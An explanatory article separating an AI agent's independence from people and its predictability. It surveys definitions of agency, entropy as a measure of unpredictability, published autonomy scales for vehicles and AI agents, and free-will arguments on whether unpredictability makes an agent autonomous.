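# Agent autonomy as a continuum: how independent and how predictable an AI agent is, and how each is measured

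## What does it mean to place an agent between predictable and autonomous?

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. In AI the word now usually means a language model that uses software tools in a loop: it runs a command, reads the result and runs another. People who build, buy or regulate such systems often rank them on a line from predictable to autonomous. A payroll program is at the predictable end because it applies the tax tables to the hours worked and prints the same payslips whenever it gets the same figures. A coding agent is at the autonomous end. A developer can describe a bug and leave while the agent reads dozens of files, rewrites a few and runs the tests.

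Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of this line in its advice to developers. It recommends "workflows", in which the developer fixes the steps in advance, for their predictability and consistency (how similarly a system behaves when given the same task again). It recommends "agents", in which the model directs its own process and tool use, for jobs that need flexibility.

The line from predictable to autonomous combines a question about control (who or what determines what the system does) with a question about knowledge (how well someone can forecast it). The line looks natural because the coding agent happens to be both more autonomous and harder to forecast than the payroll program. But a system can easily be both independent and predictable. A lighthouse lamp on an automatic timer runs for months with nobody near it, and a sailor who has the published list of lights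 can forecast every flash.

Some published definitions treat independence and predictability as one question. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, called a system automated if it follows if-then rules and always gives the same output for the same input. She called a system autonomous if it reasons with probabilities and produces a range of behaviours for the same input. Neither definition mentions whether a person approves the actions, although the paper is about weapons and how far people should supervise them. Taken literally, the test of identical outputs would class a drone as automated even if it followed fixed rules for a week without contact. It would also class a coding agent as automated if its operator had turned off the randomness in its choice of words.

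### What counts as an agent

Disagreement over how to define an agent is older than language models. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions from researchers and companies, along with a mailing-list FAQ that declined to define the term. Under the broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a thing is an agent if someone can regard it as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors (parts such as arms or motors) to change them. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. They repeatedly used a payroll program as a test case, and wondered whether it would meet IBM's requirement of "some degree of independence" by calling itself on a certain day of the month.

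Under their own, stricter definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stays idle until someone calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, a drawback they accepted in order to have a definition at all. A spell checker attached to a word processor typically doesn't qualify, but one that corrects text as the user types might.

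Franklin and Graesser also listed the properties included in various definitions of an agent. Under their own definition, every agent is "autonomous", meaning that it exercises control over its own actions. Being "flexible", meaning that its actions are not scripted, is optional. So in their scheme, a system can follow a script from start to finish and still be autonomous.

The textbook definition is more useful for a continuum because it keeps the thermostat and the payroll program on the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from this definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Calling a program an agent therefore does not imply that it has wishes or a mind.

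### Who or what settles the action

Autonomy is the general term for how far an agent, rather than a person or the rest of its surroundings, determines what it does. Independence from a person and independence from the rest of the surroundings need different names.

*Independence from people* is how far an agent works without human direction, approval or intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "autonomy" in this sense, to mean how far an agent's designers intend it to act without user involvement. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, which is what the agent can accomplish. For example, a company can require a very capable coding agent to ask permission before every command. A level of autonomy, like those engineers assign to cars and aircraft, is a step on a scale of how much a system does without people.

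An agent can choose its own means while depending entirely on people for its goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which people supply a goal and some constraints and leave the system to work out the rest. The passenger in a driverless taxi gives the address, but the taxi chooses how to drive there. It would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has to avoid collisions in less time than a human controller would need to reply.

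*Self-determination* is the degree to which an agent's internal state determines what it does next, after accounting for the influence of its surroundings. The internal state is whatever the agent carries from moment to moment, such as stored data, settings, a clock or a half-finished plan. A thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it, so it is highly independent of people, but the room's temperature determines almost all of its switching. A lighthouse's internal clock determines its next flash whatever the weather. A music box needs a person to wind it, but then the pins on its cylinder determine every note.

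Some writers define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, set out three nested classes: everything is an object, an object that serves some goal is an agent, and an agent that generates its own goals from what they call motivations is an autonomous agent. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee. Their example of an autonomous agent is a factory robot motivated to fit tyres, keep its power up and avoid breakdown. When its battery runs low, it drops the goal of fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. A coding agent that only takes up its developer's goals would not be autonomous under this definition, however long it ran unattended. Luck and d'Inverno class a robot with power but no goals as a mere object, though they remark that it could perhaps move at random.

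This standard is demanding and all-or-nothing. *Autonomy*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, compares it with "variable" autonomy, which matters more to someone designing controls. Variable autonomy comes in degrees, so a continuum has to use that kind.

Any judgment about what determines an action also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on prior choices, including where to place the boundary between the system and its environment. One of their examples is a learning program built on a neural network. An analyst can draw the boundary to include the program's pseudo-random number generator (a routine that produces random-looking numbers by a fixed recipe), or only the last few layers of the network. If the generator is inside, its numbers are part of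 the agent's internal state and the agent looks more self-determined, whereas if it is outside, the same behaviour looks caused by the environment.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is serious for a theory of what agents really are, but it matters less for measurement. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people measure it without difficulty as long as they state the frame.

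### How well someone can forecast it

*Predictability* is how accurately an observer with given information can forecast a feature of an agent's behaviour. The term means little unless the observer, the information and the feature are all specified.

Take the observer first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that some phenomena look unpredictable only until a new method or more effort turns up a pattern. The paper therefore defines unpredictability relative to a set of forecasting methods on a limited budget. In simplified notation:

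$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

Here *F_b* is the set of forecasting methods that an observer can use with resources *b*, measured in computing power, data or time. Each method *p̂* assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, *v* is the outcome that occurs, and *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse. *Q* is the average penalty of the best method in *F_b*. An observer with more resources can therefore lower *Q* even if the agent does not change.

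The paper illustrates the role of information with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows only the road can predict them well. For B, the forecaster needs to know about the fog instead. Predicting C and D requires both facts, and E and F are hard to predict with simple forecasts even when both are known. Despite the equal averages, a passenger would much prefer to be told about A. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting when language models will succeed, also limits its forecasters' computing resources and information, for instance by withholding the model's output.

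An agent's predictability also depends on whether one tries to forecast its next action, its whole route or its final result, which can differ enormously in difficulty. The taxi passenger can be nearly certain of reaching the airport but have no idea when the car will next change lanes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, a manual on unmanned aircraft that the ministry has since archived, makes this distinction in its definition of an autonomous system: the aircraft's overall activity will be predictable, but "individual actions may not be". Its entry for automated systems also ties their predictability to knowing the rules they follow.

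An agent's steps can also be easier to predict than its results. A coding agent may start nearly every job by listing the files in a folder, even when it is hard to predict whether it will fix the bug. Sometimes people don't want to predict the details. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a client who asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for surprising words. The client needs to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and sell the product.

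An observer who doesn't know how an agent works may still be able to predict its behaviour from the goal it seems to pursue. Goal-directedness is how much better the observer can predict that behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues a goal than by assuming that it does not.

### Acting unprompted and acting unpredictably

James Odell, a specialist in software design, compared agents with the "objects" of ordinary programming in ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001), and returned to the general comparison in *Objects and Agents Compared* (2002). Objects are bundles of code and data that normally run only when another part of the program calls them. Odell's 2001 account came close to separating control from forecasting, but treated both as part of autonomy. He wrote that autonomy comes in degrees and has "two independent aspects".

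Odell describes dynamic autonomy as an agent's ability to act unprompted, which ranges from wholly passive to wholly proactive. It lets the agent decide when to say "Go". Unpredictable autonomy, which he also calls nondeterministic, ranges from totally predictable to totally unpredictable, as judged by an observer in the agent's environment. An agent with this kind of autonomy can also say "No". An agent's predictability can change quickly. Odell's example is an ant that seems to wander at random while it looks for food but becomes reasonably predictable once it detects food or a scent trail. In another of his examples, a shopping agent given criteria for a gift may return with something unexpected or with nothing.

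The word "independent" is the valuable part of this. Calling unpredictability a kind of autonomy is much harder to defend, and Odell's own examples show why. He describes paint booths at General Motors that bid for incoming vehicles. A booth that is running out of work looks at the posted jobs, and it bids more for a job if it is already spraying the right colour. Odell says that it is difficult to predict which booth will paint which vehicle. For a bystander, yes. Someone with the bidding rules, the list of jobs and the state of every booth could in principle work out the winner. He also puts some of the unpredictability down to internal states that are hard to decipher even when they are public, as in neural networks. In both cases the onlooker is short of information or understanding, and it is odd to credit the shortage to the agent as autonomy. (Whether real randomness would deserve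 the credit is a separate dispute.)

### Four combinations

If independence from people and predictability are separate, all four combinations should exist, and they do.

| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of people** | A scheduled monitoring agent that checks a website every ten minutes and sends an alert if the site is down | A research agent with an open-ended question and a day to work on it |
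| **Dependent on people** | A form-filling script that a clerk starts by hand | A chatbot that samples a varied reply to each request |

Nobody prompts the monitoring agent, yet anyone who knows its schedule and its one rule can predict when it will next act and what it will do whether the site is up or down. They may not know when the site will fail, but that is uncertainty about the site rather than the agent. The research agent's next search depends on what the last one found, so a forecaster might have to do much of the research to predict its route. The clerk's script runs only when the clerk starts it, and it fills in the same boxes in the same order each time. The chatbot also waits for a person, but the same request can bring a different reply each time. Its language model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability and samples one, meaning it picks at random according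 to those probabilities.

The monitoring agent is both predictable and autonomous, and the chatbot is neither, so a single line from predictable to autonomous has no sensible place for either. An agent's column also depends on which feature is being predicted. The research agent moves to the left column if the question is whether it will hand in some report by evening.

### Entropy

"Hard to predict" needs a number, and the usual one is entropy: the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, and entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

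$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits because its output is fixed. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time falls between them. Heads carries 0.15 bits of information and tails carries 3.3 bits, so the coin's entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3 ≈ 0.47 bits. That is nearly half the entropy of a fair coin, more than the 90% figure might suggest.

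The same calculation applies to an agent's next action. Suppose that after a failed test, a coding agent opens the error log in 90% of runs and the source code in the other 10%. For an observer who knows only those frequencies, that step has 0.47 bits of entropy. If the agent had eight equally likely actions, the step would have 3 bits.

Entropy determines the lowest error a forecaster can achieve. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even the best possible forecaster, who knows the exact probability, has an average Brier score of 0.21, where the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. With zero entropy, the lowest possible error is zero, but only for an observer with unlimited resources. The paper adds that finding the perfect predictor for an arbitrary system would be intractable in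 practice, so a system can be fully deterministic and still be too difficult for anyone to forecast.

An entropy figure can combine noise with the observer's ignorance, and it does not show how much comes from each. Noise is the variation that remains even for someone who knows the agent's internal state and surroundings completely. Suppose a program prints heads or tails using a pseudo-random number generator. Each result has 1 bit of entropy for a user, who sees a fair coin toss, but 0 bits for an engineer who has the code and the generator's starting number, because she can compute the whole sequence in advance.

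## What do the existing scales of autonomy rank?

Entropy measures how hard an agent is to predict, but autonomy scales rarely use it. They sort systems into numbered levels based, depending on the scale, on who makes a decision, who has to monitor the system, how difficult the task is, or how much of a program's path a language model chooses as it runs. The same agent can therefore rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

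### Who makes the decision

One of the oldest scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers could not yet build a robot that did such work alone, but a computer could take over parts of it. For example, an operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut, have the arm repeat them, and take back the controls at any moment.

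Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide a decision between the person and the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them in a shorter form, which runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
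| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

If the operator does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, it acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what it tells the operator. A thermostat belongs near the top of the scale, even though its rule is simple, because it switches the heating without asking or telling anyone.

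A single level is too coarse for many machines, so Parasuraman and colleagues considered four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A coding agent might search the files freely and diagnose the bug by itself, but need approval before it changes anything. It would have a high level for the first two functions and a lower one for choosing an action. Even so, the single list of ten levels stayed popular. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

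### Who has to watch and take over

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, ranks driving systems by what the human driver still has to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 a single automated system assists, and at level 2 several work together while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car handles all of the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver under its stated conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

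Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent, who surveyed autonomy scales for VentureBeat, identifies two ideas behind these levels. One is the driving task, meaning steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the road. The other is the set of conditions the system's makers built it for, such as divided highways in clear weather. A level 4 car that has a problem can pull over safely by itself, whereas a level 3 car needs its driver.

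The SAE levels therefore don't rank skill. A shuttle that drives itself round one business park can be at level 4, while a car that steers itself on any motorway is at level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. Falconer adds that the idea of stated conditions is hard to apply to software. An agent that browses the web could end up on any website, and websites can change overnight.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) for systems such as drones and industrial robots. Falconer, writing in VentureBeat, describes three axes: human independence (how much supervision the system needs), mission complexity (how difficult or unstructured the task is) and environmental complexity (how predictable and stable the surroundings are). On his reading, an agent that sorts files in one folder is less autonomous than one that does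 a complex task across the open internet, even if people supervise both equally.

Only the first of the three axes measures independence from people. The other two measure how difficult the job is, so the same agent can count as more autonomous just because its operator moved it from a tidy folder to the web, as long as it still does the job.

### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The essay follows one agent through all five levels, with the same model, tools and request at each. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

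| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports | Managing the plan, and calling on the agent or approving its actions |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide up the tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point, and a shared view of progress |
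| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user which literature to explore | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | Approving consequential actions, and setting conditions for approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

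Users can edit the agent's work directly at L2, but at L3 they have to request changes. Before writing a report, for example, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, whereas an L4 agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks only for confirmation. At L5, the user can influence the work only by shutting the agent down, so an agent that accepts a correction halfway through is not at L5.

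Other scales use similar words for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. At the second level of this scale the AI is the consultant, a role that the person has at Feng's third level.

The compendium also includes a four-step scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the first step, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. The second and third steps closely match levels 5 and 6 of the older ten-level scale.

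Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general. They understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in their levels is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group.

| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | No autonomy | Depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Restricted autonomy | Can do a single automated task; all others take place under the principal's direct oversight |
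| A.2 | Partial autonomy | Can do a range of automated tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control |
| A.3 | Intermediate autonomy | Can do most tasks independently, but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | High autonomy | Can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them |
| A.5 | Full autonomy | Can do all tasks without oversight or control |

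These levels depend on both the amount of oversight and the number of tasks, which don't always change together. A lighthouse timer fits A.1 because it automates a single task, but it also fits A.5 because it does its only task without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want gradations so that regulators don't apply the same rules to very different agents. They argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both aligned with people's aims and significantly limited.

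Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a scale for programmers that ranks how much of a program's control flow (the order in which its steps run) the model decides while the program is running. VentureBeat describes its five grades. With zero stars, the program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what runs next. With one star, the model picks between paths that a programmer has written, and with two it picks a tool and the inputs for it. With three, it controls the loop, choosing each tool and deciding whether to continue. With four, it can write and run new code. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents falls roughly between two and three stars.

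The EU's AI Act (2024) refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't define them. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". An explanatory recital describes this as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The phrase therefore covers both what a system is allowed to do alone and what it is able to do alone. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, the Act classifies systems by risk, so it doesn't assign products a level of autonomy.

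### One coding agent on three scales

A developer might have a coding agent fix the same bug twice, using the same model and tools. Each time, the agent reads files, writes new code and runs it. The first time, the developer has to approve every action. The second time, the developer switches approval off, and the agent works until it finishes or gets stuck, perhaps because it needs a password. When it finishes, it reports what it changed.

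| Scale | With approval of every action | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of decision-making (1 to 10) | 5 | 7 |
| User's role (L1 to L5) | L1, judging by the user's controls | L4 |
| Control flow (0 to 4 stars) | 4 stars | 4 stars |

On the ten-level scale, the agent moves from acting only if the developer agrees to acting first and reporting afterwards. If it kept a log and reported only when the developer asked, it would be at level 8.

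The move is larger on the scale of user roles. Approval before every action is one of the controls that mark L1, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses such an agent as an example of low autonomy in a capable system. This agent doesn't fit L1 perfectly, because it makes its own plan and L1 leaves planning to the user. In the essay, an L4 agent goes ahead with its plan unless it meets a blocker or a consequential step. VentureBeat describes L4 more loosely, as an agent that proposes a plan or an action and waits for a yes or no. By that description, the agent was already at L4, and switching off approval didn't change its level.

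The agent gets four stars in both cases because it writes and runs new code. The approval prompt lets the developer block a step, but the model still chooses which step to propose.

The scales can even rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its incoming email overnight. The model can only send each message to the archive or to the billing department. Nobody approves its choices, and staff see the log only if they ask for it. This program has one star and is at level 8 of ten, while the coding agent with approval has four stars and is at level 5. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on whether autonomy means independence from people or control over the program's steps.

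A level also describes the official arrangement, which people may not follow. A developer who has clicked "approve" two hundred times may stop reading the commands, and the coding agent would then be working almost independently at level 5. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises this problem of rubber-stamping for L4, where disengaged users may approve actions they didn't intend.

### Independence and capability

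Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, rejected the whole idea of ranking autonomy on one line. They were responding to a report by the US Defense Science Board on the role of autonomy in military systems. The first myth on their list is that autonomy has a single dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish at least two: self-sufficiency, which is the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Self-directedness is close to independence from people, and self-sufficiency is closer to capability. (Neither is the same as self-determination, which concerns the agent's internal state.)

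A weak coding agent with permission to run any command is self-directed but not self-sufficient, because it may fail at the first missing file without someone there to help. A strong agent that has to ask before every command has the opposite problem. A designer might fix the first agent with a better model and the second by changing a setting, so giving both a middling score would hide which fix each one needs.

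The second myth on the University of Colorado Boulder's list is that autonomy has clearly separated levels. Coding agents give good reason to doubt this, since an agent may read any file without asking, edit files subject to a veto and delete them only after approval, which puts it at several levels within a single job. A scale can still rank one kind of decision at a time, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their four functions. Other myths on the list are that full autonomy is always desirable and that it removes the need for people to work with the machine. Any scale with "full autonomy" at the top can encourage those beliefs, even if its designers warn against them.

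Mixing independence with capability also affects how researchers test agents. Lassiter and Bent write that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that an agent passes or fails, and they give Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels as an example. This is a little harsh, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy by the absence of outside control. But every level above A.0 describes what a system "can" do or "is able" to do. The coding agent that waits for approval can fix the bug alone, and does so when the developer switches approval off. It belongs at A.2 if its level depends on the developer's engagement, and at A.3 or A.4 if its level depends on the agent's ability.

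Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep some aspects of capability off their autonomy scale. Their profile of an agent rates autonomy separately from generality (the range of tasks the agent can do), goal complexity and efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings). Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for a system with no goal, to GC.5, for one that can generate its own goals without limit. Efficacy runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world.

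Efficacy still overlaps with independence from people. A medical AI that has a limited range of actions and suggests treatments to a doctor has an efficacy of E.2, because its suggestions take effect only through the doctor. If a hospital connects the AI directly to a device that gives the treatment, its efficacy rises to E.3, and its autonomy rises too because the doctor no longer reviews each decision.

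In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the clearest answer to the objection about capability, because they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Their research agent appears at all five levels with the same model and tools. Even an agent with modest abilities can work unattended if its job is simple and narrow enough.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" used loosely for machines. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day and does thousands of sums that nobody checks. An agent that can browse the web, write files and run code has more agency but less autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

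Confusing capability with autonomy can distort judgments of risk. AI companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds by whether an agent can complete a certain task on its own, such as earning revenue. Suppose an L5 agent succeeds and an L4 agent fails because nobody is there to approve one step. The L4 agent looks safer on this test, but the two carry similar risks if any user could approve that step with a single click.

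The separation is convincing as a definition but hard to maintain in a test. The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, evaluators class it as L5. Otherwise, a user gives it the kind of help that belongs to L4, then L3, and so on until it succeeds, and the least help it needs determines its level.

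Suppose the threshold is 80%. One coding agent fixes 85% of the bugs alone, so it gets L5. Another fixes 65% alone and 82% when a user can approve steps and supply passwords, so it gets L4. The second agent may have scored lower because its developer built it to stop for approval or because its model is worse at fixing bugs, and evaluators can't tell which from the result. If they lowered the threshold to 60%, both agents would get L5 without either having changed. The test is useful for measuring how much help an agent needs, but this is nearer to Bradshaw's self-sufficiency than to the independence that a developer chose to allow.

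A developer who wants to prove the choice itself would need other evidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with a case that it stays at or below that level, and the body would test the claim. A certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools and environment, because a new tool can create new occasions for the agent to ask the user. Inspecting an agent's code could provide a first estimate, but Feng and colleagues warn that this misses how the agent and its user interact.

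### Where predictability appears

None of these scales measures how predictable the agent is. The ten levels describe who decides and who is informed, so a level 10 system might do the same thing every day or something new each time. Parasuraman and colleagues treat reliability as a secondary criterion for judging a design, not as part of its level. The SAE levels rank the driver's duties, and the OECD steps and the roles named by Morris and colleagues also describe how people and machines share the work. The EU's definition mentions only independence and capability.

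ALFUS comes closest to ranking an agent's predictability, because one of its axes includes the predictability of the agent's surroundings. A drone that follows a fixed route through gusty mountain air would score high on that axis because the gusts are hard to predict, even if its operator could forecast every turn.

The levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allow a few predictions about how agents will behave. For instance, a team of only L1 agents would sit idle, because every agent would be waiting for an operator to assign it a task. But even if two L4 agents have identical rules about when to ask for approval, one may do every job the same way while the other takes a different approach each time.

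Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention predictability only in footnotes on goal complexity. They suggest entropy as one measure of a goal's complexity and associate the simplest goals with highly predictable behaviour. Their autonomy levels include neither entropy nor predictability. Level A.4 mentions aberrant behaviour, but only as a reason for the principal to step in.

The star scale counts the kinds of choice open to the model and doesn't measure how predictable those choices are. It seems more informative about predictability because an observer can predict less from the code when the model chooses more of the steps. But systems with the same rating can differ widely. Suppose one router sends 99% of messages down one of two paths and another sends half down each. Both have one star, but for an observer who knows only those frequencies, each choice has 0.08 bits of entropy with the first router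 and 1 bit with the second.

Lassiter and Bent list four scales under autonomy, but they put consistency under an agent's interaction with its environment and predictability under learning and adaptation. They use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures. If an agent gives itself a 70% chance of success on every task and succeeds 70% of the time, its confidence matches its results perfectly but doesn't show which tasks it will fail or what it will do while working on them.

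## Does being unpredictable make an agent autonomous?

The scales above rank autonomy without measuring predictability, but some researchers define autonomy by unpredictability. In *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, a paper on systems of many interacting software agents, Nowostawski and Purvis (2007) hold that a process has no autonomy if it is entirely deterministic and predictable from a given observer's point of view. They credit the process with autonomy and a choice if the observer can't entirely predict it.

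This question combines two claims. The first is that unpredictability is enough to make an agent autonomous, and a program that acts on random numbers is a good test of it. The second is that an agent must be unpredictable to be autonomous. A person of firm principle casts doubt on this, because they can be predictable and still seem autonomous. Philosophers have long argued over both claims in debates about free will.

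### A program that acts on random numbers

Suppose an investor sets up a program to trade one share. Every morning it reads a number from a chip that measures truly random electrical noise, then buys if the number is even and sells if it is odd. Nobody can predict the next trade with better than 50% accuracy, so each trade has 1 bit of entropy. The program runs unsupervised, but it would be just as independent of people if it bought every Monday and sold every Friday. The chip lowers the program's self-determination because the program's internal state doesn't determine whether it buys or sells.

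Similarly, Lloyd (2013) points out in *A Turing test for free will* that people usually toss a coin because they can't make a decision themselves, and the coin then determines the result. He also recalls that in 1928 Arthur Eddington argued that quantum theory, in which some events are random, had removed science's objection to free will. Arthur Compton then described how an amplifier might enlarge tiny quantum fluctuations until they could affect a brain. According to Lloyd, both men later backtracked.

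The luck objection holds that an agent does not control an action that could have gone otherwise by chance alone. In Peter van Inwagen's version, from *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, but everything that had happened up to that moment was compatible with either choice. God then resets the universe to just before her choice and replays it a thousand times, and Alice lies in about half of the replays. She starts each one with the same character, reasons and thoughts, so none of these can explain why a particular replay ended in a lie.

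Alfred Mele compares two possible worlds in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and a gambler has offered him $50 to wait until 12:02. The two worlds have the same laws of nature and the same past until noon, when Bob decides to toss the coin in one and to cheat in the other. Since nothing about Bob differed before noon, the difference between the two decisions looks like luck.

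The objection is about chance at the moment of choice. Mele has suggested that chance could be less of a problem earlier, when it affects which considerations come to mind before the person weighs them. Similarly, a coding agent might generate ten candidate fixes at random and keep the one that passes the most tests. An observer can't predict the candidates, but the agent's own rule determines which one it keeps.

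Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, instead introduces chance after the agent has made a choice. His agent travels between Linux computers and collects the names of the users logged in to each. A deterministic component first chooses how to travel, either in a circuit that returns to the starting machine or by hopping to a machine drawn at random. A second, random component then keeps that choice, replaces it with the random hop or stops the agent, each with a set probability. Sanchis requires both components because, he says, an agent with only the first would be a simple program, and one with only the second would behave chaotically and not be autonomous.

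The random component protects the agent from outside command, as intended, but so would a loose wire that lost one order in ten. If the programmer raised the probability of keeping the chosen policy from 90% to 100%, Sanchis would have to reclassify the agent as a simple program, even though it would still choose its policies in the same way and for the same reasons.

### A refusal that everyone foresees

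An accountant has refused for thirty years to sign false accounts. When a new manager asks her to sign some, her colleagues put the probability that she will refuse at 99.9%, an entropy of about 0.01 bits. They are confident because they know her values and how she behaves under pressure. She would be less predictable if she sometimes gave in, but it would be strange to call her more autonomous.

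Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains why the accountant's refusal is her own. People have desires, such as wanting a drug, and also desires about which desires should move them to act. In Frankfurt's account, someone acts of their own free will when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. The accountant wants to refuse, and she wants that desire to move her. Frankfurt contrasts such people with an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wishes his craving did not move him to act.

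A forecaster could predict the accountant and the addict equally well, since she refuses every time and he takes the drug every time. But only she acts on a desire she wants to act on, so predictability can't explain the difference between them.

Critics of Frankfurt object that a brainwasher could implant the endorsement along with the desire. This is a serious problem for his account as a complete theory of autonomy, but it doesn't support the claim that autonomy requires unpredictability, because a brainwasher could also implant a tendency to act unpredictably.

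### The case for a link

Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) hold that people have free will and that they could not have it if the past fixed every choice. If it did, everything a person did would ultimately stem from events before their birth. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane gives the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She tries to make herself stop and help while also trying to make herself go on. Kane suggests that this conflict leaves the outcome undetermined. He denies that the result is mere luck, because whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

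This is a good answer to anyone who compares an undetermined choice to a muscle twitch. It explains why either outcome would belong to the businesswoman, but not why one effort succeeded and the other failed, which is the question Mele raises by comparing worlds.

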